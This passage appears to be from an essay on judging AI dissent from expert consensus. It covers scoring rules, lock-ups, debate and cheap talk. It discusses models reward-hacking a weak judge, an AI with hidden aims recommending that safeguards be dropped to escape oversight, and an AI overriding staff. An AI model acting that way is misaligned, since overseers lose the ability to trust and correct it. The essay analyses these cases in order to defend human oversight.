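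gain = ln(AI's probability for what happened / experts' probability for what happened)

Suppose experts see a 5% chance that a regulator will withdraw a new drug within a year, and an AI says 30%. If the regulator withdraws the drug, the AI scores ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79. If not, it scores ln(0.70/0.95), or −0.31. An AI that repeats the experts' 5% scores zero either way.

The AI gains on average by dissenting if the true chance of a withdrawal is above about 15%. But a tally of who was right would usually count against the AI, even if its 30% estimate were correct.

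The next table shows what the AI can expect if it thinks the chance is 30% but considers reporting something else.

| Reported chance | Gain if withdrawn | Gain if not | Average gain if the chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the experts' figure) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 1.10 | −0.11 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1.79 | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 2.48 | −0.87 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 2.89 | −2.25 | −0.71 |

The AI earns the most reward by reporting honestly. It gives up some of the gain if it shifts its report toward the experts' view, and it ends up with a loss if it exaggerates its disagreement too much. Subtracting the experts' score doesn't change this, because the AI's report doesn't affect that score.

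*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) applies the same idea to prediction markets with the Brier score. An AI's "Alpha Score" is the market's Brier score minus the AI's own, so copying the market price earns zero. Under this rule, the drug warning would earn a positive score on average if the true chance were above 17.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. The main practical difference between the Brier and logarithmic rules is how they treat certainty. An AI that gives an event a 0% chance gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score if the event happens, so a developer who uses that rule may want to limit forecasts to between, say, 1% and 99%.

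### How many questions it takes

A good forecaster can easily have a bad run. If the AI correctly gives each of five unrelated drugs a 30% chance of being withdrawn, there is still about a 17% chance that the regulator withdraws none of them.

With logarithmic scores, a principal can see how much such a run should count, because the total gain measures the strength of the evidence. A total of 3.0 means the outcomes were 20 times as likely under the AI's forecasts as under the experts'. After five misses, the total is −1.5, which favors the experts by between four and five to one. A principal who started with even odds should now give the AI's figures an 18% chance of being correct. If the regulator withdraws the sixth drug, the total rises just above zero.

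If 30% is correct, the AI gains 0.32 per question on average, so it needs about nine resolved questions to reach 20-to-1 evidence. This is a favorable case because the disagreement is large, the questions are unrelated, and one of the two forecasts is exactly right. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score. An AI would have that advantage if it were exactly right and differed from the market by 14 percentage points each time. Detecting half that advantage takes about four times as many predictions.

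There is no quick way to confirm that a single forecast was good. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) defines beating the market as having a better expected score under the true probabilities. In most markets nobody can observe those probabilities, so researchers have to average over many outcomes.

Developers already train models on such scores. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120b trained on the same data with five proper scoring rules. All five rules reward honesty in theory, but they produced different forecasters. The model trained on the logarithmic score gave the probabilities that best matched how often events happened, while the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score. A developer who wants a principal to be able to take an AI's "30%" literally therefore has some reason to prefer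 the logarithmic rule, though this is one experiment with one model.

*AlphaBet* (2026), which also trains forecasting agents, separates two ways a forecast can go wrong. The AI may have missed available information, or its forecast may not match the information it found. A proper scoring rule makes it best for the AI to report the forecast that matches what it found, but doesn't guarantee that it has found enough to justify dissent.

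### When the answer is years away

When a question will take a long time to settle, the simplest approach is to record the AI's forecast and wait. This scores the AI on what actually happened, but the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. Waiting can also fail when people act on the AI's warning. If doctors stop prescribing a drug after the AI warns about it, the predicted harm may never appear, and the AI gets a bad score for a useful warning. The principal could leave out warnings that people acted on, but the record would then contain only the warnings that nobody found convincing.

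A developer could instead ask a panel of experts in two years whether the AI was right. But the AI would then score best by predicting the panel's verdict. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the experts are wrong, and a 50% chance that they would recognize such a mistake within two years. It would score best by reporting 15%, so the training would teach it to halve its dissent. The AI could also score well by anticipating fashions in expert opinion, or by persuading the panel. Hiding its forecast from the panel would reduce the risk of persuasion, but not the other problems.

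Past disputes have known answers, so a developer can score an AI on hundreds of them in a day. However, the AI may remember how they ended, and Tao and colleagues found that web searches often reveal the outcome even with date filters. An AI can also do well by always disagreeing if most of the cases are famous episodes in which the experts were wrong. A fair test would include every dispute that met a rule fixed in advance, and use a model whose training data ended before anyone knew the answers. Even then, the results would apply best to the kinds of dispute that eventually get resolved.

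The most promising option for long forecasts is probably to score predictions about intermediate events. In the earlier example, an AI put the chance that a country would default within ten years at 30%, or about 3% a year, while economists put the ten-year chance at 5%. Watching for a default for one year gives very little evidence, because the AI's average gain is only 0.03 even if it is correct. But suppose the AI's reasoning also implies a 60% chance that the country's foreign-currency reserves will fall sharply this year, and the economists say 30%. If the AI is right about that, its average gain is 0.19, over six times as much.

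That gain is evidence about the reserves, and it is evidence about the default only if the two are closely connected. An AI might predict reserves very well and still be wrong about why countries default. It might also choose intermediate predictions that are easy to get right and have little to do with the dispute. The principal should therefore ask both sides, before the year begins, which results would count against their view. Bond prices are a poor test because an AI graded on them is again trying to predict the consensus.

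A developer can combine these methods by basing the training reward on intermediate predictions, using past disputes as a test, and leaving the long-term forecast unscored until the outcome is known.

### Lock-ups

Investment funds have a similar problem, since investors may withdraw their money before a good bet pays off. Many hedge funds limit withdrawals by contract. A *lock-up* stops investors from taking money out for a set period after they invest, usually about a year. Funds may also require notice or allow withdrawals only on certain dates.

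Hombert and Thesmar (2014), in *Overcoming limits of arbitrage*, examined whether such protection helps, using hedge fund returns from 1994 to 2007. Among funds that investors could leave within three months, a bad year, meaning one in which the fund earned less than a safe government investment, lowered the next year's expected return by 3.9 percentage points, but among funds with longer waits it raised it by 1.4 points. After very good years, protection made no clear difference, which fits the idea that it matters mainly when investors want to leave.

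Hombert and Thesmar's results don't show that a fund would recover faster if it locked in its investors. In their model, funds choose more protection when their bets are more likely to look bad before paying off, so the protected funds were probably pursuing different opportunities from other funds. The result for lock-ups alone becomes too weak to rule out chance after adjusting for each fund's strategy. The result for notice periods and withdrawal dates holds up better.

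Early judgment can do harm even if investors don't withdraw their money, because managers change what they do to avoid looking unskilled. *Hedge funds, signaling, and optimal lockups* (Linnainmaa and Moreira, 2018) models a skilled manager who can make a bet that usually loses a little but occasionally pays a lot. Investors see only the returns, so they may mistake this manager for an unskilled one. The manager therefore avoids the bet and tries to look good sooner. Investors expect this, so they treat poor short-term returns as even stronger evidence of low skill, which makes the bet even riskier for the manager.

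The model, calibrated to the hedge fund industry, implies that the average manager of a new fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation, and that the average manager who survives the first year gives up 0.80. These are model estimates, not measured losses, and they already assume that funds choose the best length of lock-up. A longer lock-up would give skilled managers more freedom but also trap investors with unskilled ones.

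Linnainmaa and Moreira say their mechanism applies whenever a principal is unsure of an agent's ability and the agent can make itself look better now in ways that worsen later results. An AI fits this description if training rewards it for getting quick approval.

### Why most funds let investors leave

Most funds offer little protection, which seems strange if it is so useful. At the end of 2002, 96% of the money in US mutual funds was in *open-end* funds, which let investors withdraw at any time. Stein's *Why Are Most Funds Open-End?* attributes this to competition between managers.

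If every fund is closed, so that investors can't leave early, a good manager can attract more money by opening the fund, because a bad manager would be afraid to do the same. Other good managers follow. Bad managers then have to follow too, since staying closed would reveal that they are bad. Eventually every fund is open, and investors can no longer judge a manager by whether the fund is open, but all the managers now have to worry about withdrawals.

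Investors can end up worse off when funds are open. In one of Stein's examples, a skilled manager can make a bet that returns about 25% a year if held to the end, but has a one-in-ten chance of being worthless to anyone who sells early. Skilled managers of open funds put only 5% of their money into it, and investors get back an average of $1.10 per dollar, compared with $1.20 if all funds were closed. In another example, the bet can lose only 10% of its value along the way. Managers of open funds then put half their money into it, and investors do better than with closed funds, getting back $1.27 per dollar, because they can also leave bad managers early.

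A dissenter deserves more protection when a correct dissent is likely to look worse before it resolves. For example, a warning about a slow rise in loan defaults deserves a long trial because it may look wrong for two years, but a claim about a mistake in a calculation doesn't need one.

AI developers may face the same competitive pressure as Stein's managers. A company that lets customers cancel at any time looks confident in its product, and a rival that asks for three years of patience looks as if it has something to hide. If so, principals who want a long trial will probably have to set one up themselves. Fortunately, an investor in a locked fund risks money, whereas a principal can record an AI's dissents without acting on them. A protected trial would need:

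- a length fixed in advance, based on how long the questions take to resolve
- a log of every dissent, with its date, its probability and the experts' figure
- a stored copy of the model that nobody retrains on unresolved disputes
- permission to stop early for faults that someone can check immediately, such as invented evidence
- a limit on what the principal risks on the AI's advice before the trial ends

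If an AI produces six large, unrelated dissents a year, and each takes a year to resolve, collecting nine results takes about two and a half years, longer than most models stay in use. But the principal can keep scoring a model's forecasts after retiring it and ask its successor the same open questions. If their answers are similar, the old model's record is some evidence about the new one.

In Linnainmaa and Moreira's model, locked-in managers who have fallen far behind start betting heavily again, because only a big win can save them when the lock-up ends. A developer that keeps only models whose total score passes some threshold at the end of a trial similarly favors models that gamble. The developer would do better to treat the score as evidence that continues to accumulate.

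### Why a bonus for disagreement fails

A developer worried about sycophancy might reward dissent more than agreement. Suppose an AI earns one point whenever it correctly agrees with the experts and ten points whenever it correctly disagrees, with no penalty for mistakes. If it thinks there is a chance p that the experts are wrong, its expected score is higher if it disagrees whenever 10p is greater than 1 − p, which is true for any p above 1/11, or about 9%. The AI could be wrong in ten of eleven disputes and still score as well as if it had agreed every time.

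Contests create a similar incentive even if nobody intends to reward disagreement. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen show in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* that forecasters exaggerate their differences when only the most accurate one wins a prize, because those further from the consensus have fewer rivals. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum argue in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that forecasters also stray further from the consensus when their pay depends more on publicity, and they found this pattern in two decades of forecasts for US economic growth.

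Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem if the developer rewards only the top scorer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Three forecasters, who know only that the two biases are equally likely, have to predict a long series of tosses before it begins. One says 2/3 for every toss, another says 1/3, and the third says 1/2, which is the honest forecast given what they know.

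The honest forecaster has the best expected logarithmic score, about −0.69 per toss compared with −0.75 for each of the others. But in a long series, one of the gamblers will almost certainly have guessed the bias correctly and will finish first, with the honest forecaster second.

A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the highest score can end up rewarding overconfidence. If a hundred of the test questions depend on whether there is a recession, the winner will probably be a model that was too sure about the recession and happened to be right. To avoid this, the developer can reward each model for its score rather than its rank, and count a group of questions that share a cause as little more than one question.

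### What the experts expect each other to say

Some methods are designed to find the right answer without waiting for an outcome. One, used in the earlier example about the capital of Pennsylvania, chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than predicted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) explains why it should work.

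Suppose people know that 90% of them would say yes to a question if the answer were yes, and that 60% would still say yes if the answer were no. They don't know which answer is correct, so on average they predict a yes vote somewhere in between, such as 80%. If the correct answer is no, "no" gets 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 20%. If the correct answer is yes, "yes" gets 90% instead of the predicted 80%. In both cases the correct answer gets more votes than predicted, even though most people say yes.

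Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and was 14% for general knowledge. The art questions show how a panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its average member. An average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. All the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so a majority vote counted that one fact many times.

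After an AI dissents, a principal could privately ask each expert whether the AI is right and how many of the experts will say so. Suppose 30 of 100 experts think the AI is right, but the group predicted, on average, that only 15 would. The AI's answer is then surprisingly popular, even though most experts reject it. The poll could reveal doubts that experts keep to themselves because they think they are alone.

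The method works only if enough people answer, answer honestly, and have a reasonable idea of how opinion would divide if each answer were true. Some of them must also already have the evidence, so the method is not much help when an AI has found something that no expert has seen. If the evidence misleads everyone, the method will give the wrong answer too. Most tests of the method have used factual questions, as *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* points out before applying the method to sports and elections.

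A related method can identify individual experts. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) used people's predictions about other people's forecasts to decide whose forecasts to weight more heavily. On 500 yes/no problems, this method beat existing methods that also didn't use track records.

The surprisingly popular method is less suited to panels of AI models, as the test by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggested. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from theory, arguing that the method works on people because it corrects a shared bias, and that capable models have less of this bias. That explanation is questionable because models often make the same mistakes. Their main proof assumes that models err independently, though they also extend their results to cases where models don't.

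Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* rewards people for predicting others' answers accurately and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If enough people take part and the others are honest, honest answers earn the most. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes using this method to train models, but notes that the advantage of honesty shrinks toward zero when everyone already knows how opinion is divided, or when people give the same answer for different reasons. An expert consensus is often public knowledge, so the incentive to be honest may be weakest in the disputes where a principal most needs it.

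### Letting models argue before a judge

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. To apply this to dissent from experts, a developer could have one copy of a model argue against the expert view and another defend it, then reward whichever copy convinces the judge.

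Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can overcome a judge's mistaken beliefs. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Judges who questioned a single AI adviser, assigned to argue for one of the statements, did no better than before. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate also raised human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19, by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser didn't help.

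These are real improvements, but a verdict from a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is weak evidence. Suppose a principal gives an AI's dissent a 10% chance of being right, and the AI then wins a debate before such a judge. If the judge is equally accurate whichever side is right, the chance rises only to about 13%. In Carro's experiments, roughly the most confident quarter of judgments were correct 75% of the time. A win before a judge that accurate would raise the chance from 10% to 25%.

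When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterward did not improve accuracy further. In panels of copies of one AI model, discussion could lower accuracy, because judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. A principal should therefore have judges vote before they talk to each other.

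Debate had mixed effects on AI judges without planted beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them.

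Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a principal can run the same test before relying on debate. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit, so a long exchange may be unnecessary.

Using debate for training is harder, because models learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on math problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training with the judge alone.

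The critic in this experiment is in much the same position as a dissenting AI. In early trials without a word limit, it learned to write longer and longer critiques and won almost every dispute, because the judge was biased toward longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. A developer who rewards an AI for convincing a judge that the experts are wrong should expect the same problem, and should regularly check the judge's verdicts on disputes with known answers.

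Human judges also have biases. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which people saw GPT-4's answers to difficult questions and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. In a dispute between an AI and experts, a judge may be biased toward either side. The principal can reduce this bias by not telling the judge which side is the AI's. The judge then assesses only the arguments, and the principal can take the two sides' track records into account afterward.

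## Dissent from an AI whose aims are in doubt

A radiologist who doubts an AI's alert usually worries that the alert is a mistake. If the AI might be steering toward an outcome of its own, the radiologist also has to ask whether it would have raised the alert even if the alert were false. An AI has *aims* in this sense if its outputs tend to bring about some result, whether or not it has human-like desires. Training might give it an unintended tendency to gain approval or resources. Its developer might build it to favor the developer's own products, or an outsider might tamper with it.

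### What an unsupported statement can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much a well-informed adviser can tell a decision-maker who wants something slightly different. They modeled *cheap talk*, meaning statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener can't check.

Suppose a bank's credit experts have approved a batch of loans. An AI thinks they were too lenient, and the bank asks it how many hours to spend re-examining the batch. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the AI knows it. The bank wants to spend exactly that many hours, but the AI's training has made it prefer 10 more.

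If the bank took the AI at its word, the AI would say 60 when the right number was 50. If the bank knew about the bias and subtracted 10, the AI would say 70, and so on, so the bank can't rely on any exact figure. But the AI could instead say only "a few" or "many", which the bank would take to mean 0 to 30 hours or 30 to 100. The bank would then spend the average for that range, either 15 hours or 65. If the right number is 20, the AI would like 30 hours. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, it has no reason to lie. The AI is indifferent only when the right number is exactly 30, because it would then like 40 hours, which is halfway between 15 and 65.

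More generally, let b be the gap between what the two sides want, as a share of the whole range. The largest number of different statements that can carry information, N, is the largest whole number for which:

2N(N − 1)b < 1

| Gap between the AI's aim and the bank's | Most statements the bank can tell apart | Bank's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 0 hours |
| 1 hour | 7 | 6 hours |
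| 5 hours | 3 | 13 hours |
| 10 hours | 2 | 18 hours |
| 25 hours or more | 1 | 29 hours |

With a gap of 25 hours, the bank does no better than if it had never asked the AI. These results are also the best cases, because the model allows another outcome in which the bank ignores the AI and the AI has no reason to say anything useful.

An AI's statements are more informative when they go against its own leaning. If an AI that favors more checking says "a few" hours are necessary, the bank can narrow the answer to a range of 30 hours, while "many" leaves a range of 70. The bank can therefore take the lower answer fairly literally.

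In the model, the bank knows how far the AI's aims differ from its own. A real principal usually doesn't know this and may have to judge it from the AI's past statements.

### Short and distort

Investors have the same difficulty with anonymous critics of a company. A critic may have found a real problem, or may want to profit by pushing the share price down for a few days, a practice known as *short and distort*.

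*Short and Distort* (Mitts, 2020) looked for signs of it on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish articles about companies, often under pen names. The study covers articles from 2010 to 2017 that recommended shorting a company worth at least $2 billion. It compares 1,720 pen-name articles with articles by named authors about similar companies. Share prices fell by about 1% relative to expectations after both kinds of article. After the pen-name attacks, prices regained about 31% of that fall by the fifth trading day. They showed no such pattern after attacks by named authors.

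One of the attacks was on Insulet, which makes insulin pumps. On November 29, 2016, an author called SkyTides claimed to have evidence that the company had paid off a whistleblower. The shares fell about 7% in two days, then rose above their earlier price by December 5. The day before the article appeared, someone had bought a large number of put options, which gain value when a share falls. Mitts found unusual trading in put options around pen-name attacks in general, but acknowledged that this can't prove the authors made the trades.

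To explain why investors keep listening, Mitts uses a model by Benabou and Laroque in which investors gradually learn whom to trust. Suppose investors think there is an 80% chance that an author is honest. Honest authors are right 90% of the time, and dishonest ones, who report the opposite of what they think, are right 10% of the time. After one wrong prediction, investors should lower their estimate to 31%. But if the author starts again under another pen name, the estimate goes back to 80%. Consistent with this, Mitts found that the suspicious patterns occurred when authors had a clean record or no record.

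A principal should be careful about relying on an AI's good record. Accuracy on routine questions, where the AI gains nothing by misleading anyone, is weak evidence of accuracy on a question where it would gain. A new model name also shouldn't erase an old model's bad record. In *Short and Distort* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Mitts suggested making websites responsible for punishing repeat manipulators, because they know who is behind each pen name and could do it without banning pen names. AI developers are in a similar position, since they know which earlier model a new one came from.

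Short sellers dispute the study. Prentice (2022), in *How a Columbia professor became the scourge of activist short sellers*, reports that Carson Block of Muddy Waters attributed some of the trading patterns to company earnings announcements. Block also called Mitts's paid work for companies under attack a conflict of interest. Mitts had disclosed consulting on such matters and said he stopped working for targets of activist short sellers in April 2020. According to Institutional Investor's *The DOJ’s Short Seller Probe Was the Star of a Debate*, by Block's count only about 20% of the authors were short the shares they wrote about.

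That count relies on what authors disclosed, and a manipulator might not disclose a position honestly. The point about earnings is harder to dismiss, because Mitts matched articles on nine characteristics, including the company's size, its industry and the hour of publication, but not on how close they were to an earnings announcement. Even if the study is right, more than two-thirds of the average fall remained after five days, so an investor who ignored every anonymous attack would have missed a lot of useful information.

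### The case against Andrew Left

A short seller can also mislead people without saying anything false about a company. Andrew Left published research as Citron Research and often appeared on business television. On June 1, 2026, a jury in Los Angeles convicted him of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and of 12 more counts of securities fraud. It acquitted him on four others.

*Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, describes one example in which Left bet on a stock rising rather than shorting it. In November 2018 he wrote to a portfolio manager proposing to make "fast money" on the chipmaker Nvidia, and asked for a case that the shares were undervalued, drawn from the best ideas in analysts' notes. He then bought options and, with Nvidia trading at about $144, told his followers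 that it would reach $165 before it fell to $120. Within two hours he had sold those positions, with the shares at about $150, for a profit of at least $960,000.

The case against short seller Andrew Left was about what he concealed, mainly that he planned to trade against his own advice almost immediately. He had published a disclaimer that he might trade at any time, but prosecutors argued that he should have said that he would trade, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. They didn't have to show that his research was wrong. Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) notes that some of the companies he attacked did get into trouble with regulators for fraud.

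Block thinks the judge wrongly applied a rule about half-truths that courts developed for companies selling shares. Left also argued that forcing commentators to reveal their trading plans violates free speech. The trial court rejected that argument, but an appeals court may disagree. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that Left also challenged the verdict because the jurors had filled in an outdated form and found him guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge that wasn't part of the trial. In late August 2026, Left was due to be sentenced on August 31 and planned to appeal.

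The conviction may discourage honest critics as well as manipulators. Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026) describes it as a threat to activist short selling in general. So far, though, activists have mostly responded by being more explicit about their trading plans. Muddy Waters used to say it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its position on publication, and has since added "possibly all." This disclosure helps readers and doesn't stop anyone from accusing a company of fraud.

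### Getting information from a source you don't trust

A principal can learn a lot from the dissent of an AI with doubtful aims if the principal doesn't have to take the AI's word for it. The simplest case is a claim that someone can check. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would have been just as convincing if it had come from a known liar. Specific objections are usually easier to check than general ones, which is a reason to prefer them. Investors seem to prefer them, judging by how share prices react to short sellers' accusations.

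If an AI could easily show its evidence but doesn't, the principal should be suspicious. Economists similarly argue that sellers with good products will prove their quality, so buyers assume the worst about anyone who offers no proof. Mitts points out that this reasoning fails when people have innocent reasons for holding back. An author may use a pen name because an employer forbids publishing or a company might sue. An AI that reads scans may likewise be unable to describe what it has detected. Its silence is then weak evidence of bad aims, but the principal still has nothing to check except its record.

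Checking an AI's claims one at a time isn't always enough, because a set of true statements can mislead. The SkyTides article stated few facts that Insulet could have shown to be false. It referred to "allegations" and "evidence" without saying how strong they were, and it inferred a payoff mainly from the fact that a court had sealed some documents. To catch misleading selection, someone has to look at what the AI left out. For example, if an AI cites five studies against a drug, the principal can ask a pharmacologist to search for all the studies of that drug, without mentioning which five the AI chose.

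Reasoning that others can repeat is useful for the same reason. Left had already decided on the conclusion when he asked for a case for Nvidia, and an AI can write a case like that for almost any conclusion. The principal can give the same data to an analyst who doesn't know the AI's conclusion and see whether the analyst reaches it too. A model from another developer could do the analyst's job more cheaply. That would help if the first AI's aims were the problem, but much less if both models make the same mistakes.

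Dissent is also more credible if acting on it gives the AI no extra power, money or freedom from supervision. The principal can often arrange this by separating the AI's claim from its request. Say an AI reports that a power company's plan for a heat wave will cause blackouts, and asks for direct control of the grid to prevent them. Engineers can test the claim and, if it holds up, change the plan themselves without giving the AI control. But an AI could still give advice that brings it no immediate benefit in order to earn trust for later, so the lack of benefit is better evidence that the advice is sound than that the AI is trustworthy.

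### When the advice is to remove a safeguard

An AI may disagree with security experts who think people should review all its work. It could be right, since some reviews waste time. But an AI that aims to avoid oversight would advise against the reviews whether or not they were useful, so the advice is evidence about the AI's aims.

Suppose a principal thinks there is a 2% chance that an AI has this hidden aim. Suppose also that an AI with the aim would recommend dropping a safeguard in 50% of the cases it looks at, and an honest AI would do so in 1%. Out of 10,000 cases, the AI would have the hidden aim in 200 and recommend dropping the safeguard in 100 of them. It would be honest in the other 9,800 and recommend dropping the safeguard in 98. A recommendation to drop the safeguard therefore raises the chance that the AI has the hidden aim from 2% to about 50%.

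A more persuasive argument doesn't lower that figure if both kinds of AI can argue equally well. An independent test of the safeguard could show whether the recommendation is sound. The principal shouldn't treat every such recommendation as proof of bad intent, because then no AI could point out that a safeguard was useless. But someone who doesn't depend on the AI needs to run the test, and the existing safeguards should stay in place until they finish.

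Irreversible steps call for extra checking even if they don't affect oversight. Suppose an AI tells a hospital to delete an archive of old scans that its doctors want to keep. Deleting it would save $10,000 if the AI is right that nobody will need the scans, and cost $1 million if it is wrong, so the hospital should delete it only if it is more than 99% sure the AI is right. If the hospital thinks there is a 2% chance that the AI is misleading it and the scans will be needed, nothing the AI says can raise the hospital's confidence above 98% unless someone can verify it. If the hospital could restore the archive later for $5,000, being 34% sure would be enough.

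Anthropic's constitution (Askell et al.) asks Claude to apply a similar caution to its own reasoning. If Claude meets a seemingly compelling argument for crossing one of its absolute limits, it should stay firm, even if it produced the argument itself and can't immediately refute it.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to tell people things they may not want to hear, but they emphasize different things. Askell and colleagues want Claude's confidence to follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even if this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. They also ask it to scrutinize convenient conclusions at least as hard as inconvenient ones. On politically divisive questions, they want Claude to keep its opinions to itself by default.

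OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is somewhat more cautious about dissent than Anthropic's constitution. It says the model should focus on accuracy, rely on good sources and avoid flattering the user. By default, the model should explain the significant views on a disputed question and put minority views in context without giving them too much weight. This doesn't require a model to repeat a false consensus. But if a model has found something that no reliable source has reported yet, the Model Spec gives it less encouragement than the constitution does to say that the experts are wrong.

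The two companies are closer on what a model may do when it disagrees. Under the constitution, Claude can raise concerns, propose an alternative, ask for further authorization or decline to take part. It shouldn't lie, sabotage the work, secretly do it badly, or resist being shut down or retrained. The Model Spec says a model should point out problems with a user's plan but respect the user's final decision, within OpenAI's limits. It also says a model working on its own should stay within the scope people have agreed to.

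Both documents also cover what a model should do if it thinks it has discovered a crime. OpenAI doesn't want its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by reporting people to the authorities on their own initiative. Anthropic accepts that unauthorized whistleblowing could be justified in principle, after Claude has tried everything else. But for now it wants Claude to basically rule this out, because it doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough. Claude may still use a reporting channel if someone with the authority to do so has given it one.

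The main difference is that Anthropic gives Claude more room to decline tasks that Claude itself finds morally wrong, while OpenAI ties refusals more closely to its own written rules. Askell and colleagues also limit this freedom. They want Claude to refuse in order to avoid taking part, and warn that an AI could use the threat of refusing as leverage to get its way.

### Free to disagree, not free to override

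These policies amount to a rule that an AI may disagree with its principals but not override them. One objection is that people will sometimes ignore an AI that is right. If an AI sees that a nurse is about to give a patient ten times the safe dose and nobody reads its warning, the rule forbids it to lock the pump without permission, and the patient may die.

Some invented figures show what the rule might cost. An AI helps run a national power grid, and on 1,000 occasions it is sure that the staff are making a mistake. It is right 900 times. Acting on its advice saves $1 million each time it is right and costs $5 million each time it is wrong. Overriding the staff every time would therefore gain $900 million minus $500 million, or $400 million.

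Now suppose the AI can only warn the staff. If they heed 700 of the 900 correct warnings and 30 of the 100 mistaken ones, the gain is $550 million. The rule then costs nothing, because the staff catch most of the AI's mistakes. But if they heed only 400 of the correct warnings and the same 30 mistaken ones, the gain falls to $250 million, and the rule costs $150 million. The rule's cost therefore depends largely on how well people listen. A principal who forbids an AI to override anyone has a stronger duty to take its objections seriously, especially when delay is expensive.

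The argument so far assumes that the AI is trying to protect the grid. An AI with other aims might cause a disaster costing $100 billion if it were free to override the staff. Even a 0.15% chance of that would cancel out the $150 million. The company would therefore have to be more than 99.85% sure of the AI's aims before letting it override the staff, and no current test can justify that much confidence. An AI with bad aims could also claim to be preventing a blackout.

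Askell and colleagues concede that Claude might be right that acting on its own would be good, and might even have good reason to be confident. But the people in charge don't have the same evidence, and they need an AI they can trust based on the evidence they do have. This is the best argument for the rule, because it doesn't assume that people are wiser than the AI. It also means the rule should loosen if people get better at verifying an AI's aims and judgment, and Anthropic says it intends to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

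Another objection is that the line between speech and action isn't clear. Left moved share prices by publishing his opinion, and an AI that advises millions of people could change an election or start a bank run just by answering questions. Freedom to disagree therefore has to come with a duty not to deceive or manipulate anyone. Otherwise an AI could get around the ban on overriding people by misleading them into doing what it wanted.

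The rule also allows machines to act faster than people can. A car with automatic emergency braking can brake if the driver fails to, but people tested the system and decided in advance when it should do so. A hospital could likewise authorize an AI to pause a pump whenever the dose is above a fixed limit, and require it to alert a nurse immediately. The hospital would have given the AI this power for a specific danger and could take it away if the pauses did more harm than good.

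## When to investigate, hedge or act on AI dissent

If an AI may warn people but not override them, someone has to decide what to do about each warning. That decision depends on how likely the warning is to be right, how bad the danger is, how much money or effort it would take to check or avoid, and whether people can later undo whatever they do in response.

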